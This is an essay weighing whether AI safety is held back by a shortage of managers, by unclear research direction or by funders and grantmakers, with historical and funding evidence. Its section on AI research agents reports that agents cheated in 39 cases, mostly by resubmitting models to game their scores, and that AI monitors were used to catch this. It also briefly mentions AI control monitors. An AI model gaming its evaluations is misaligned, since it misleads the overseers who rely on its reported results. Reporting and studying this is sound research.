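*Industrializing a small field*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, takes as its model the Manhattan Project, the American programme that grew very quickly from a small research field and built the first atomic bombs. It argues that AI safety must quickly turn from a community into an industry, and should do so by approaching senior people directly instead of waiting for them to apply.

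The American atomic bomb project started slowly. A letter about the possibility of such a bomb, signed by Albert Einstein and dated 2 August 1939, took ten weeks to reach President Roosevelt. British scientists later worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium instead of tons, but the head of the American uranium committee locked their reports in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States and pressed people until they paid attention. The post gives most of the credit to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organised America's wartime research. Bush won Roosevelt's backing and personally recruited a handful of eminent academics, including the presidents of Harvard and MIT, who brought in many of the country's physicists.

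The post describes the individual events accurately, citing Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for the reports in the safe, but it tells them in a misleading order. Bush went to see Roosevelt in June 1940, more than a year before Oliphant's journey in the summer of 1941. The uranium committee already belonged to Bush's organisation when its chairman put the reports away. The work therefore stalled even after authority and money had arrived, because one badly placed manager did nothing. This makes the episode better evidence for the importance of good managers than the author seems to have intended.

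The post also says little about what happened after the scientists joined. The army took charge in 1942 and appointed Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon and was not a nuclear physicist. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford with its own managers. But Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist who had never run a large organisation, led the laboratory at Los Alamos. The project used an outside manager for construction and an inexperienced insider for research, which roughly fits the argument about context.

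The project employed over 100,000 people at its peak, but most of them built and operated factories, so that total, like the headcount of an AI company, exaggerates how much the research grew. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar for Bush's organisation, is a closer comparison. It grew from a few dozen people in late 1940 to nearly 4,000 by 1945, so a research organisation can expand about a hundredfold in five years. The lab did so by recruiting physicists who had already led groups at universities, so it didn't have to train its first leaders.

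Wartime conditions helped in ways that AI safety can't easily copy. Universities released their staff, and scientists had an obvious reason to leave their own research. Engineers could also test a radar set by pointing it at an aeroplane. There is also selection bias in the example, because people remember the wartime projects that succeeded and seldom draw lessons from the others.

These differences weaken the analogy more than they weaken the recommendation to recruit senior academics directly. The post's example is Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, whose 2010 paper deals with opponents who will cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. Researchers studying how to verify agreements about AI have adopted the idea. The author found no public sign that an AI safety funder had offered Aumann and Lindell money to do more. A private approach would leave no public sign, and the post acknowledges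 that a British programme, the Alignment Project, already funds several cryptographers. Aumann and Lindell are still a good example of people who would need little supervision.

The author would go further and persuade whole computer-science research groups to change their focus, which could ease a shortage of leads more than recruiting individuals does. A professor with eight students adds nine researchers to the field and already supervises eight of them. In the invented field of 1,000 people, growth from groups like this would require no promotions. But the professor must want to change subject and must learn enough about AI safety to choose good questions.

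Boyd Kane, in a piece that *Industrializing a small field* lists as related reading, proposes avoiding supervision by paying bounties for research. By his figure, fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants, which he blames on mentors' limited capacity. Someone would still have to decide which questions deserve a bounty and judge the answers. This work may take far less time than mentoring when the answer is a proof or working software, but not much less when it is a complicated experiment that the judge would have to repeat.

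### Which safety work resembles company engineering

How much the companies' growth matters for AI safety depends on what the new staff would do. Safety work resembles company engineering when a manager can describe a task in advance, several people can work on separate parts of it, and a colleague who knows little about AI risk can tell whether it is finished.

Security is probably the closest match, because protecting a model's files from thieves is much like protecting any other valuable software. Building tools to run safety tests on models is also a close match. Anthropic's filing mentions using Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, which suggests some of this work is already routine enough for a machine to do under an engineer's direction. Since well-defined jobs require less context, managers from ordinary software companies should be able to lead these teams.

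Work that depends on choosing the question is very different. Someone deciding what evidence would show that an AI system is not deceiving its developers can't split the problem into tasks for a team of forty. Running experiments within someone else's agenda, the skill most in demand in MATS's interviews, falls between engineering and choosing the question. It can look like engineering once the experiment is clear, but the researcher has to go back to the lead after a surprising result.

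Suppose half of the invented field's 1,000 people do engineering-like work, where one lead can direct twelve others, and half do research, where one lead can still direct only six. The field would then need about 110 leads instead of 143. Doubling only the engineering half in a year would add 500 people and require 38 new leads, or about 4% of the staff who aren't already leads. Doubling only the research half would also add 500 people but require 71 new leads.

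A funder who wanted to spend a lot of money quickly would therefore have good reason to start with security and testing tools, and to recruit managers for that work from industry. The 500 engineers could start without waiting for the field to train new research leads, but someone would still have to decide which tests were worth building.

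## Whether unclear research direction is the real limit

Deciding which safety tests are worth building requires knowing what would make AI systems safer. Some researchers think hardly anyone knows this well enough yet. If they are right, the field has already run out of projects that are clearly worth doing, and new managers would only help more people do work of doubtful value.

Employers seldom name unclear research direction as their problem, but Wildeford thought they might have it without noticing, so surveys of hiring managers are a poor test. Researchers' accounts of their own agendas and experiments in which AI agents did the research are better evidence.

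### An argument from 2021

*How to turn money into AI safety?*, a 2021 LessWrong post, makes an early version of the objection. It argues that the field could spend more money by training people, enlarging existing groups and founding new ones. It also argues that supervision would limit how fast this could happen, because a new recruit needs guidance from someone the organisation already trusts.

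John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied that the field had a more basic difficulty. He called AI safety "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers did not yet know how to frame the problem, which questions to ask or how to divide it into smaller problems. Nobody knew what to put in a textbook, and training programmes could not tell which skills mattered. Organisations could absorb few extra people because they did not understand the problem well enough to give each person a separate piece of it.

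The point about separate pieces applies most directly to managers. Their job is largely to hand out and coordinate such pieces, so a better manager has little to coordinate if nobody can divide the problem.

The post's author agreed that the field was confused but didn't think this stopped it from growing. The author had questions about GPT-2 and GPT-3, then-current language models, but no time to test them, and could have supervised about one more person on that work. The author thought spare questions like these were enough to train someone, and that a new organisation needed only people who were useful to talk to. Engineering needed a leader with a single vision, but the established safety groups already had people working on many different things.

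Wentworth accepted this for small sums, and probably for what funders were spending at the time. He expected it to fail with large sums, because funders who don't know what they are looking for end up rewarding people who are good at impressing funders, and the more they spend, the more people learn to do it. Another reader thought too little money would have the same effect, because each rejection teaches applicants to copy whatever they think the funder likes, whereas people with secure incomes would do what seemed best to them.

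One reader in the same discussion gave a good reason to think that confusion might call for more people and fewer managers. If nobody knows which approach will work, many people should try different ones, and they don't need to wait for a textbook or a particular supervisor. A shared supervisor might even do harm by getting everyone to see the problem the same way. But the reader added that exploring widely works best for people with some intuition about what is promising, and that beginners may do better to follow one approach until they develop that intuition. So the argument applies much more to experienced independent researchers than to the thousands of newcomers now leaving fellowships.

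### Too few questions, or too few written down

"Unclear direction" can mean that few good questions exist because nobody has worked out what to study. It can also mean that experienced researchers have plenty of good questions but haven't written them down clearly enough for a stranger to work on them. Funders should pay people to come up with questions in the first case and to write them down in the second, where they could expect results within months.

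More research directions are written down now than in 2021. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, published a guide to 21 areas of technical research it wanted to support and marked its favourites. One favourite was finding inputs that make language models break their developers' rules, especially in a competent, goal-directed way. A capable engineer could start on that without new theory.

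*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) described an attempt to do almost exactly what Wentworth had said organisations could not. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, where Pfau worked, starts with a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe, and breaks its broad claims into sub-problems that different people can work on at the same time. Some of these concern debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can assess their claims.

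Neither example shows that the field has enough good questions. A list of 21 areas might reflect a funder's uncertainty about which of them matter. And if a safety case leaves out an important danger, solving all of its sub-problems won't make the system safe.

A researcher at the same institute gave the strongest recent defence of the objection. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) argues that AI is rapidly taking over the execution of research, and that alignment work is now limited mainly by the ability to turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which of them matter. He writes that in three of its five research agendas, his team explicitly says it has not found the right precise questions.

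One of Africa's examples is the "persona" of a language model, the fairly consistent character it seems to adopt. Before anyone can measure a persona, they have to decide whether it is a state the model tends to return to, a hidden variable, a cluster in the model's internal activity or something else. An AI system can suggest twenty definitions, but Africa thought a person would still have to judge which one captured what people were worried about. He expected AI to make this work perhaps twice as fast but not to take it over within 18 months.

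These agendas fit the claim that too few good questions exist. The teams have a concern but haven't yet turned it into a question they could write down for an outsider. But five agendas from one government team are a small sample, and the team took on unusually theoretical problems. Africa relied mostly on notes from conversations with people at AI companies and other groups, and described the quantitative evidence on this kind of work as thin.

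Some of his other evidence is already out of date. He expected AI to take over mathematical work more slowly than experimental work, and noted that the best model at the time solved 37.5% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 98% for its GPT-6 Astra model on a corrected version of that set. This undermines his forecast for mathematics more than his main claim, because someone had already stated those problems precisely and knew the answers.

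### Paying for answers

Boyd Kane, who was about to start a MATS fellowship, proposed a public website for research bounties, where researchers would post open questions, organisations would attach money to them, and anyone could try to answer. The proposal makes sense if good questions exist and few people write them down.

He thought the money would be useful partly as information. He had avoided some questions because they might be dead ends for reasons he couldn't see, and he would have known from a $10,000 Anthropic bounty that somebody knowledgeable considered the question worthwhile. Winning one would also give a researcher proof of ability that didn't depend on connections, which might help with the insular hiring that critics complain about.

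Kane saw that judging the answers would be hard. He suggested that an organisation could bet that no paper answering its question would reach a certain number of citations. A researcher who had written such a paper could bet the other way just before publishing it, and would collect the money if enough people found it useful and cited it. A reader objected that citations favour people who already have academic connections, and that a beginner can't wait a year to be judged.

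An experienced MATS mentor was pessimistic about research bounties. Checking an answer takes a long time, and few questions are both important and precise enough for a bounty. The mentor expected to get more research done per hour by mentoring.

An invented example shows when that would be true. Suppose a researcher needs 15 hours to write a question clearly enough for strangers and 5 hours to judge each answer, while mentoring one fellow takes two hours a week for 12 weeks, or 24 hours. Assume that a bounty and a fellowship each produce one good result. The bounty takes 20 hours with one answer and 25 with two, so mentoring is the better use of time once there are two answers. If the researcher could check each answer in half an hour, a bounty with 17 answers would still take less time than mentoring.

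Bounties therefore suit questions whose answers are easy to check. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney (2026) placed AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a system that is working against its developers, between hardware and alignment in how easily a judge can verify progress. A prize could go, for example, to whoever uses a weak model to build the monitor that most reliably catches a stronger model misbehaving. He also thought some interpretability problems were suitable, and pointed to a $50,000 competition that the trading firm Jane Street ran with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

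Paying only for finished work also excludes people who need income to pay rent. One reader of Kane's proposal could not work unpaid for nine months in the hope of a £60,000 bounty, but would have taken a £40,000 salary with a good chance of another £20,000. Someone would have to decide who gets that salary, which brings back the grantmakers the bounty was supposed to make unnecessary. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay from May 2026, also favours paying for results, partly because its author was unsure how much good more ordinary grants would do.

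### AI agents as a test

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little help, offer a way to tell whether research is limited by a shortage of managers or by unclear direction. Agents don't need to be recruited, coached or motivated, so they should remove much of the limit if the problem is a lack of people to do that work. If the problem is a lack of good questions, agents should do well only where somebody has already chosen the question. Two studies from the summer of 2026, both using Claude Opus 4.8, come close to testing this.

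In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults of language models to fix, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. All five could read one another's results.

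The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

If an untrained model scored 0.4 out of 1 and the trained one scored 0.7, the method closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests. That mean falls to zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others. Separate checks disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

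The agents succeeded on all ten faults. Their best-scoring methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

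Chen and colleagues warned against treating this as a direct contest. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Even so, one eight-hour idea from a researcher paid $150 an hour cost $1,200, more than the $960 it would cost to run five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each. The agents' cost does not include the computers that trained the models.

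Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own approach. This does little to answer the research-direction objection, because the agents chose only the method. People had already chosen the ten faults, found or built tests for each and decided what would count as success. Chen and colleagues suggested a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents look for promising methods, and people refine them. They also noted that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test.

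The agents needed supervision too, though not from line managers. They produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to check by rerunning them. One AI monitor read each method's code before training, and another compared the code with the agent's description. A later search found 39 cases of cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic, one through its fellowship programme, so the company had an interest in the result. However, the researchers published their code and tests for others to check.

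### What happened without a test to aim at

The second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave each agent a research question but no score to raise. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how language models' personas are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to powerful computers and the open web. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result.

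The agents surveyed the literature and did all the engineering, which included fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches, according to the reviewers. But both reviewers rejected the finished papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, because the agents had tested those hypotheses on small or artificial data and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

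The agents had plenty of time and money left. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both used less than half of their model-use budget. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the criticisms that the human reviewers made later, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over with a different approach.

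The study is small, and its reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. Several of its designers disclosed that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. One of the two reviewers was Africa, who four or five months earlier had published his argument that judgement was the scarce input. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews for others to examine, and they plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

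This result is evidence against the view that writing questions down would be enough. Experienced researchers chose and wrote the agents' question, but the agents still didn't produce useful research, because the hard decisions came later. Someone had to notice that the data was too weak, that a failed experiment hadn't settled the question, or that the whole approach should be abandoned. Human newcomers may be better at this than the agents were, but they learn it mainly from supervisors, and people who answer a bounty would have no supervisor.

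It looks like a research manager could have caught some of these failures. Someone who checked progress twice a week, without choosing any research questions, would have seen that exploration had ended 37 hours early and that most of the money was unspent. A repeat of the data-detection project comes close to testing whether this would have helped. Kirgis and colleagues ran a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a loop that restarted it whenever it stopped early and gave it a fresh review each time. The model found better data than the first agent had, but it still ran experiments too small to settle anything, spent its whole budget in just over two days and contributed nothing new. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that keeping a project moving is a poor substitute for research judgement.

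Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK institute, that alignment research contains many vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so poor judgement may go unnoticed. They distinguish a plan that clearly fails to find a solution from one that produces convincing results with errors that neither people nor agents detect. A large, well-run organisation of human researchers could also produce such errors, and better management would then make them more persuasive.

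*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes that funders spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years, with automated labour as the obvious way to spend it quickly. The two experiments suggest that this money would probably help a lot with faults that already have good tests, and much less with the problems that Africa's team could not yet state.

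*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives another reason more capable AI might not solve the problem. It argues that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers matter more than intelligence. It therefore disputes some forecasters' expectation that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, once AI systems are good enough to do it.

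That diagnosis is closer to the management-bottleneck claim than to the research-direction objection, since better tools alone don't make it possible to build an institution in six months. But "institutional capacity" could include access to models, computing power and agreed ways of checking results, as well as managers. If the paper is right, safety organisations should grow before the critical period begins, though not necessarily by hiring people to run teams.

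### Whether the objection restates the claim

Defenders of the management-bottleneck claim can reply that research leads choose directions, so a field without clear directions doesn't have enough research leads. That is one of the three shortages people mean when they talk about managers. Africa himself described the kind of judgement needed to choose a direction as "research-lead-shaped".

I expect most people on both sides would accept this limited point. Much of the dispute is then about which kind of senior person is missing, and the objection still fully applies to anyone who wants to hire heads of operations or research managers first.

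But the reply doesn't work if the whole field is confused. Someone promoted to research lead gets a title, a team and a budget, but no better idea of what to study, so ten new leads who share the same doubtful assumptions would organise ten more doubtful projects. The reply works best if good leads have more questions than they can pursue, as was the case in the 2021 post.

AI tools make this difference more important because each lead will need more questions. Suppose a lead has five researchers who each finish a project every six months. The lead needs ten new questions a year, which takes 200 hours if finding a good one takes 20. If AI tools let each researcher finish in two months, the lead needs 30 questions and 600 hours, about a third of a working year. If a research manager then made it possible to double the team, the lead would need 60 questions and 1,200 hours. Experienced researchers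 would find some of the questions themselves, but a lead with a team of newcomers would have little time for anything else.

So a research manager can ease the shortage for a while, but then the lack of good research questions becomes the limit. Africa concluded that funders should stop paying for people who mainly carry out experiments and instead back people with good research judgement. Technical organisations, however, told MATS that they wanted people to run experiments. Africa also suggested hiring people with management experience, because they have thought about how to organise many workers and could apply this to AI agents.

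### When the diagnoses recommend different actions

For much of the field's work, it makes little difference whether the main limit is a shortage of managers or unclear research direction. Recruiting a professor who already leads a group adds both supervision and research judgement. Security and testing tools have fairly clear goals, so neither diagnosis is a reason to delay them. The two diagnoses lead to different recommendations for research whose direction is still in doubt.

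| Decision | Too little management capacity | Good questions, but few written down | Too few good questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research lead's spare day | Supervise another person | Write up questions for strangers | Read, think and test odd ideas |
| The next hire | A research manager | A researcher who can write up and judge problems | Someone with an unusual approach of their own |
| Fellowships | Add places as supervisors become available | Let fellows start from published questions | Take fewer people and give them longer |
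| AI agents | Use them where they need less oversight than staff | Give them questions with answers that are cheap to check | Use them to suggest definitions and test them quickly |

The spare day is probably the most important row, because it is what the field has least of. A lead who spends it supervising a sixth researcher can't also spend it working out whether the first five are studying the right thing. Supervising is the better choice if the lead is confident in the agenda. If the lead has doubts, taking on a sixth researcher makes the day harder to get back, because a larger team is harder to redirect and its members will have built their plans around the old direction.

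An organisation can quickly find out which column describes it. Before advertising for a research manager, its leads could list the next five projects they would start if they had the staff, with a sentence on what result would make them stop each one. Leads who finish the list in an afternoon probably do need a manager, but if they can't get past the second project, a manager would have very little to do.

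## Whether funders are the real limit

A research lead can have good projects and a manager ready to run them, and still be waiting for a grant. People who blame funders for this disagree about the cause. Some say there is too little money. Some say funders have the money but are too cautious, so they turn down risky projects, give less than applicants need or take months to decide. Others say funders want to spend more but employ too few grantmakers, the people who find, assess and recommend projects.

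If funders have too little money, the remedy is new donors. If they are too cautious, it is a lower bar for grants, and if they have too few grantmakers, it is faster hiring. These problems are hard to tell apart from outside because rejected applicants get much the same email in each case.

### What funders lacked in 2023

In July 2023, John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had told him for years that they had more money than promising projects, but that this had reversed within a month or two. He had heard that one recent grant round attracted far more promising applications than it could pay for, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants and was paying for his own work, no longer had enough money. He was relying on casual conversations and didn't know whether the change would last.

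Readers traced the change to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. FTX's money had encouraged many people to start projects or enter the field. When that funding ended, they stayed and applied to other funders.

However, when one reader asked Open Philanthropy staff about this at a conference, the staff blamed a lack of qualified grantmakers. Ajeya Cotra, who had begun making technical safety grants in November 2022, was still the only person there who mainly funded that work. She had put off inviting open applications because she couldn't have kept up with them.

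Cotra's situation shows how a shortage of staff can look like caution to a founder. In Open Philanthropy's experience, new organisations with young founders caused complications that grants to academics did not. Its senior staff had not had time to work out a policy on such organisations, so Cotra, who had too much to do, had to think through each one from scratch. This made her more reluctant to start.

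The Long-Term Future Fund had the opposite problem. One of its managers thought it was limited mainly by money and strategic vision, and much less than before by a shortage of grantmakers or good applications. The fund scores proposals from −5 to +5, and it had raised the average score required for funding from 2.0–2.5 to 2.9.

One of Wentworth's readers compared the two funders' AI safety grants for 2022. Open Philanthropy made 53 grants worth over $70 million, an average of about $1.3 million. The Long-Term Future Fund made 135 grants worth about $5 million, an average of about $38,000. The reader suspected that a small grant takes about as much work as a large one, because a funder knows less about a stranger than about an established group. The money a funder can give away is then roughly:

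money per year = grantmakers × grants each can handle × average grant

A funder with few grantmakers can only spend more by making larger grants, and it will prefer groups it already trusts. The reader concluded that Redwood Research might get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an unknown researcher could get $10,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund.

The obvious solution was for Open Philanthropy, which already supplied much of the smaller fund's money, to give it more. Another reader doubted that Open Philanthropy was short only of staff. It had publicly raised its bar for grants after FTX collapsed because there was less money in total, as a funder does when it is rationing money. So in 2023 people could fairly make all three complaints, two of them about the same funder.

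### The money that is waiting

By 2026 the richest donors had money to spare. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, to causes including global health. They still had about $21 billion, half of it in their foundation, Good Ventures, the main funder of Coefficient Giving. They want to give away most of their fortune as fast as they can, but it keeps growing, and they gave away less than 3% of it that year.

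Much more funding may follow. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued at about $37.8 billion at the company's price in February 2026. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders could give to anything. For comparison, Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) estimated total AI safety spending at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

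Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team of AI grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that most of the tens of billions of dollars philanthropists hoped to give or invest was held up because there were so few advisers. He expected a new grantmaker to direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. He was recruiting at the time. He also expected Good Ventures to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, but Coefficient Giving's hiring notice that month gave the same figure for AI and biological risks together.

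Two months earlier, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work full-time. He had low confidence in the estimate, which took him 20 minutes, and thought the number might be 70 to 90 if it included programme leaders and advisers. Hazell had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years to join another funder, the Astralis Foundation. He wrote that he had regularly seen proposals that were plausibly good enough rejected or left in the queue too long, mostly because nobody had time to assess them.

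This is the most direct evidence that funders have too few grantmakers, because Hazell knew why the proposals had failed. But he did not report how many proposals there were or what became of them, and he was urging readers to become grantmakers.

The growth of Coefficient Giving's technical safety team is better evidence. As the team tripled to three grant investigators, its grants rose from about $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and the team judged that a dollar did about as much good as before. If the team had been running out of good projects, the extra grants should have been worse. The team was judging its own work, though, and the value of a safety grant can take years to become clear.

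Other funders were still short of money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) described three rounds as an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses temporary recommenders to choose its grants. He struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, found plenty in 2024, and found even more in 2025, when many were growing beyond what the fund could support. He also didn't have enough time to seriously investigate all the exciting ones.

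Money was even scarcer for political work. US law bars private foundations such as Good Ventures, however rich, from paying for election campaigns and severely restricts their support for lobbying groups. In 2025 both Open Philanthropy and Longview told a Washington advocacy group that its area had more good organisations than their donors could fund, and the group closed.

### Fifty grantmakers and 1,400 staff

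One commenter on Muehlhauser's post did some arithmetic and couldn't see a shortage. Extending McAleese's estimates gave about 1,400 people working on AI safety, and the commenter assumed 50 grantmakers, a number that was probably too low:

1,400 ÷ 50 = 28 staff per grantmaker

If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker is responsible for about three organisations. Many of the 1,400 people work at companies or in government and need no grants, and many grants are renewals, which should be quick to process. The commenter asked what this estimate left out.

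A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that it was the wrong ratio to use. The field's current staff are partly a result of past grants, so what matters is how many people could work on AI safety if funded. Finding and launching new projects also takes far more time than renewing existing grants. Even a renewal can involve advice on strategy and hiring, and one colleague had helped Heron, a security group, choose which problems to work on.

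The commenter was not convinced. They argued that the ratio of grantmakers to researchers must matter, because if there were one grantmaker for every researcher, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. They also objected that the proposed alternative has no natural limit, since almost anyone could work on AI safety if someone paid them.

Both have a point. At a ratio of 28 to 1, fifty people can easily look after the existing field, but grantmakers mostly say they lack time to create a larger one. Suppose a grantmaker works 1,600 hours a year and, like Hazell, spends a third of them on things other than grants, leaving about 1,070. Renewing three organisations at 20 hours each takes 60 hours. If finding a founder and launching a new organisation takes 300 hours, the grantmaker can launch three a year. Fifty grantmakers could then launch 150 a year, which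 is more organisations than McAleese found in the whole field.

Nothing like that seems to be happening. The hours are invented, and launching an organisation may take 1,000 hours rather than 300, in which case more grantmakers would help a great deal. It's also possible that grantmakers look for founders and don't find them, in which case extra grantmakers would mostly compete for the same few people.

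Muehlhauser has described both grantmakers and founders as scarce. Five months before his post on grantmakers, he wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025) that most activities that would help had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications for them. In the later post he acknowledged that founders were scarce too, but said grantmakers could find more of them by spending more time looking, often outside their own networks. In September 2026 his employer, Coefficient Giving, opened a public call for founders, *Project Tailwind*.

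Another reader therefore thought the value of extra grantmakers depended on whether this "active grantmaking" works, and had not seen good enough evidence to be confident that it does. Muehlhauser reported strong success but gave no figures. Hazell wrote that many of the most impressive successes were too sensitive to describe. The best-known one he mentions is MATS, which received its first $250,000 in 2019 and had five fellows in its first cohort. But the students who started it apparently already had the idea, so it shows the value of funding a small, odd proposal more than that of headhunting.

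Grantmakers also do something between the two. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving, who wrote *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. He describes research he would fund, pitches ideas to researchers and steers applicants towards more ambitious plans. This work probably needs a founder less often, since many of the researchers already have a job and a group.

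### Signs of caution

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes chosen grants for SFF, told Muehlhauser he thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each make good use of another $10 million. SFF's temporary recommenders investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to groups like these. If that works, he asked, why couldn't Coefficient Giving do the same instead of leaving money in an account?

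Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and other funders have less money. It may be able to use more money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar for value. It may have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, when grantmakers don't have time to look again. Or it may still be in the queue for review.

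These answers contain all three complaints about funders: money from elsewhere is scarce, Coefficient Giving sets a high bar, and it has too few staff to do the checking. Muehlhauser didn't say how common each reason was, which would be the most useful fact in the dispute. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

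Funders seem willing to make large grants to organisations they trust. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, almost 28 times Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant in 2022. But we would also expect a funder with little time to make one large grant to a well-known group, and newcomers may have a very different experience.

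Cautious funders could also slow a group's growth through the conditions they set. Hazell wrote that a grantmaker can shorten a grant, ask for a smaller budget for one part of the work, or release the second half only if the group reaches certain milestones. A group that is sure of its money for only six months would be unwise to offer a senior manager a permanent job. But Hazell also described pushing applicants to be more ambitious and suggesting roles they hadn't thought of. Nobody in this argument has pointed to a grant that capped how many people a group could hire.

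Slow decisions are easier to document. Astralis Foundation promises a final decision within eight weeks in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, its 2026 call for proposals worth about $10 million. SFF's rounds closed between April and July 2026, and it planned to announce recommendations between September and November. An organisation that finds a good head of operations in May would struggle to keep that person waiting until September to learn whether it can fund the salary.

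Funders also rule out some kinds of work. By early 2025 Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main donor, had stopped funding many right-leaning American think tanks, many think tanks abroad, and research on whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. If so, Good Ventures' restrictions leave some of the better projects to other donors, and hiring more grantmakers to advise Good Ventures wouldn't change this.

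Funders have reasons to be careful. In 2017 the couple's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit, a grant that one of Muehlhauser's readers thought looked fairly terrible in hindsight. Funders also remember the collapse of FTX, when people had left jobs for a field that could no longer pay them. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, also depended heavily on AI investments, so several sources of funding could shrink together.

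The risk that AI shares will collapse doesn't clearly give funders a reason to move more slowly, since a donor who expects a collapse has good reason to sell some shares and make grants now. It is a better argument for giving organisations several years of money at once, so that they can hire managers without relying on next year's share price.

### Grantmakers without foundation experience

In mid-2025, the head of the Washington group that closed made a different criticism, about the backgrounds of funders' staff. He looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff of five funders (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF) on LinkedIn and in their official biographies. He found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation, though a few had worked at ordinary charities. Most had moved into the funding bodies from research or community-building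 within effective altruism.

He thought this explained why they judged applications informally. For five years he had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Judges scored each application against published criteria, which included points for results such as how many clients had health insurance. The organisers averaged the scores and published them. He wanted AI safety funders to do the same, and to explain themselves in writing whenever they overruled the scores. The rejection emails he received contained no scores, and he couldn't tell from them how anyone had compared his group with a research organisation.

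He had lost his funding and had an obvious interest in the answer. His comparison also has a weakness, which he partly recognised. A shelter can count occupied beds, but he argued that nobody gets clear feedback on whether AI governance work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Awarding points for the number of meetings with congressional staff might make decisions more consistent without making them better.

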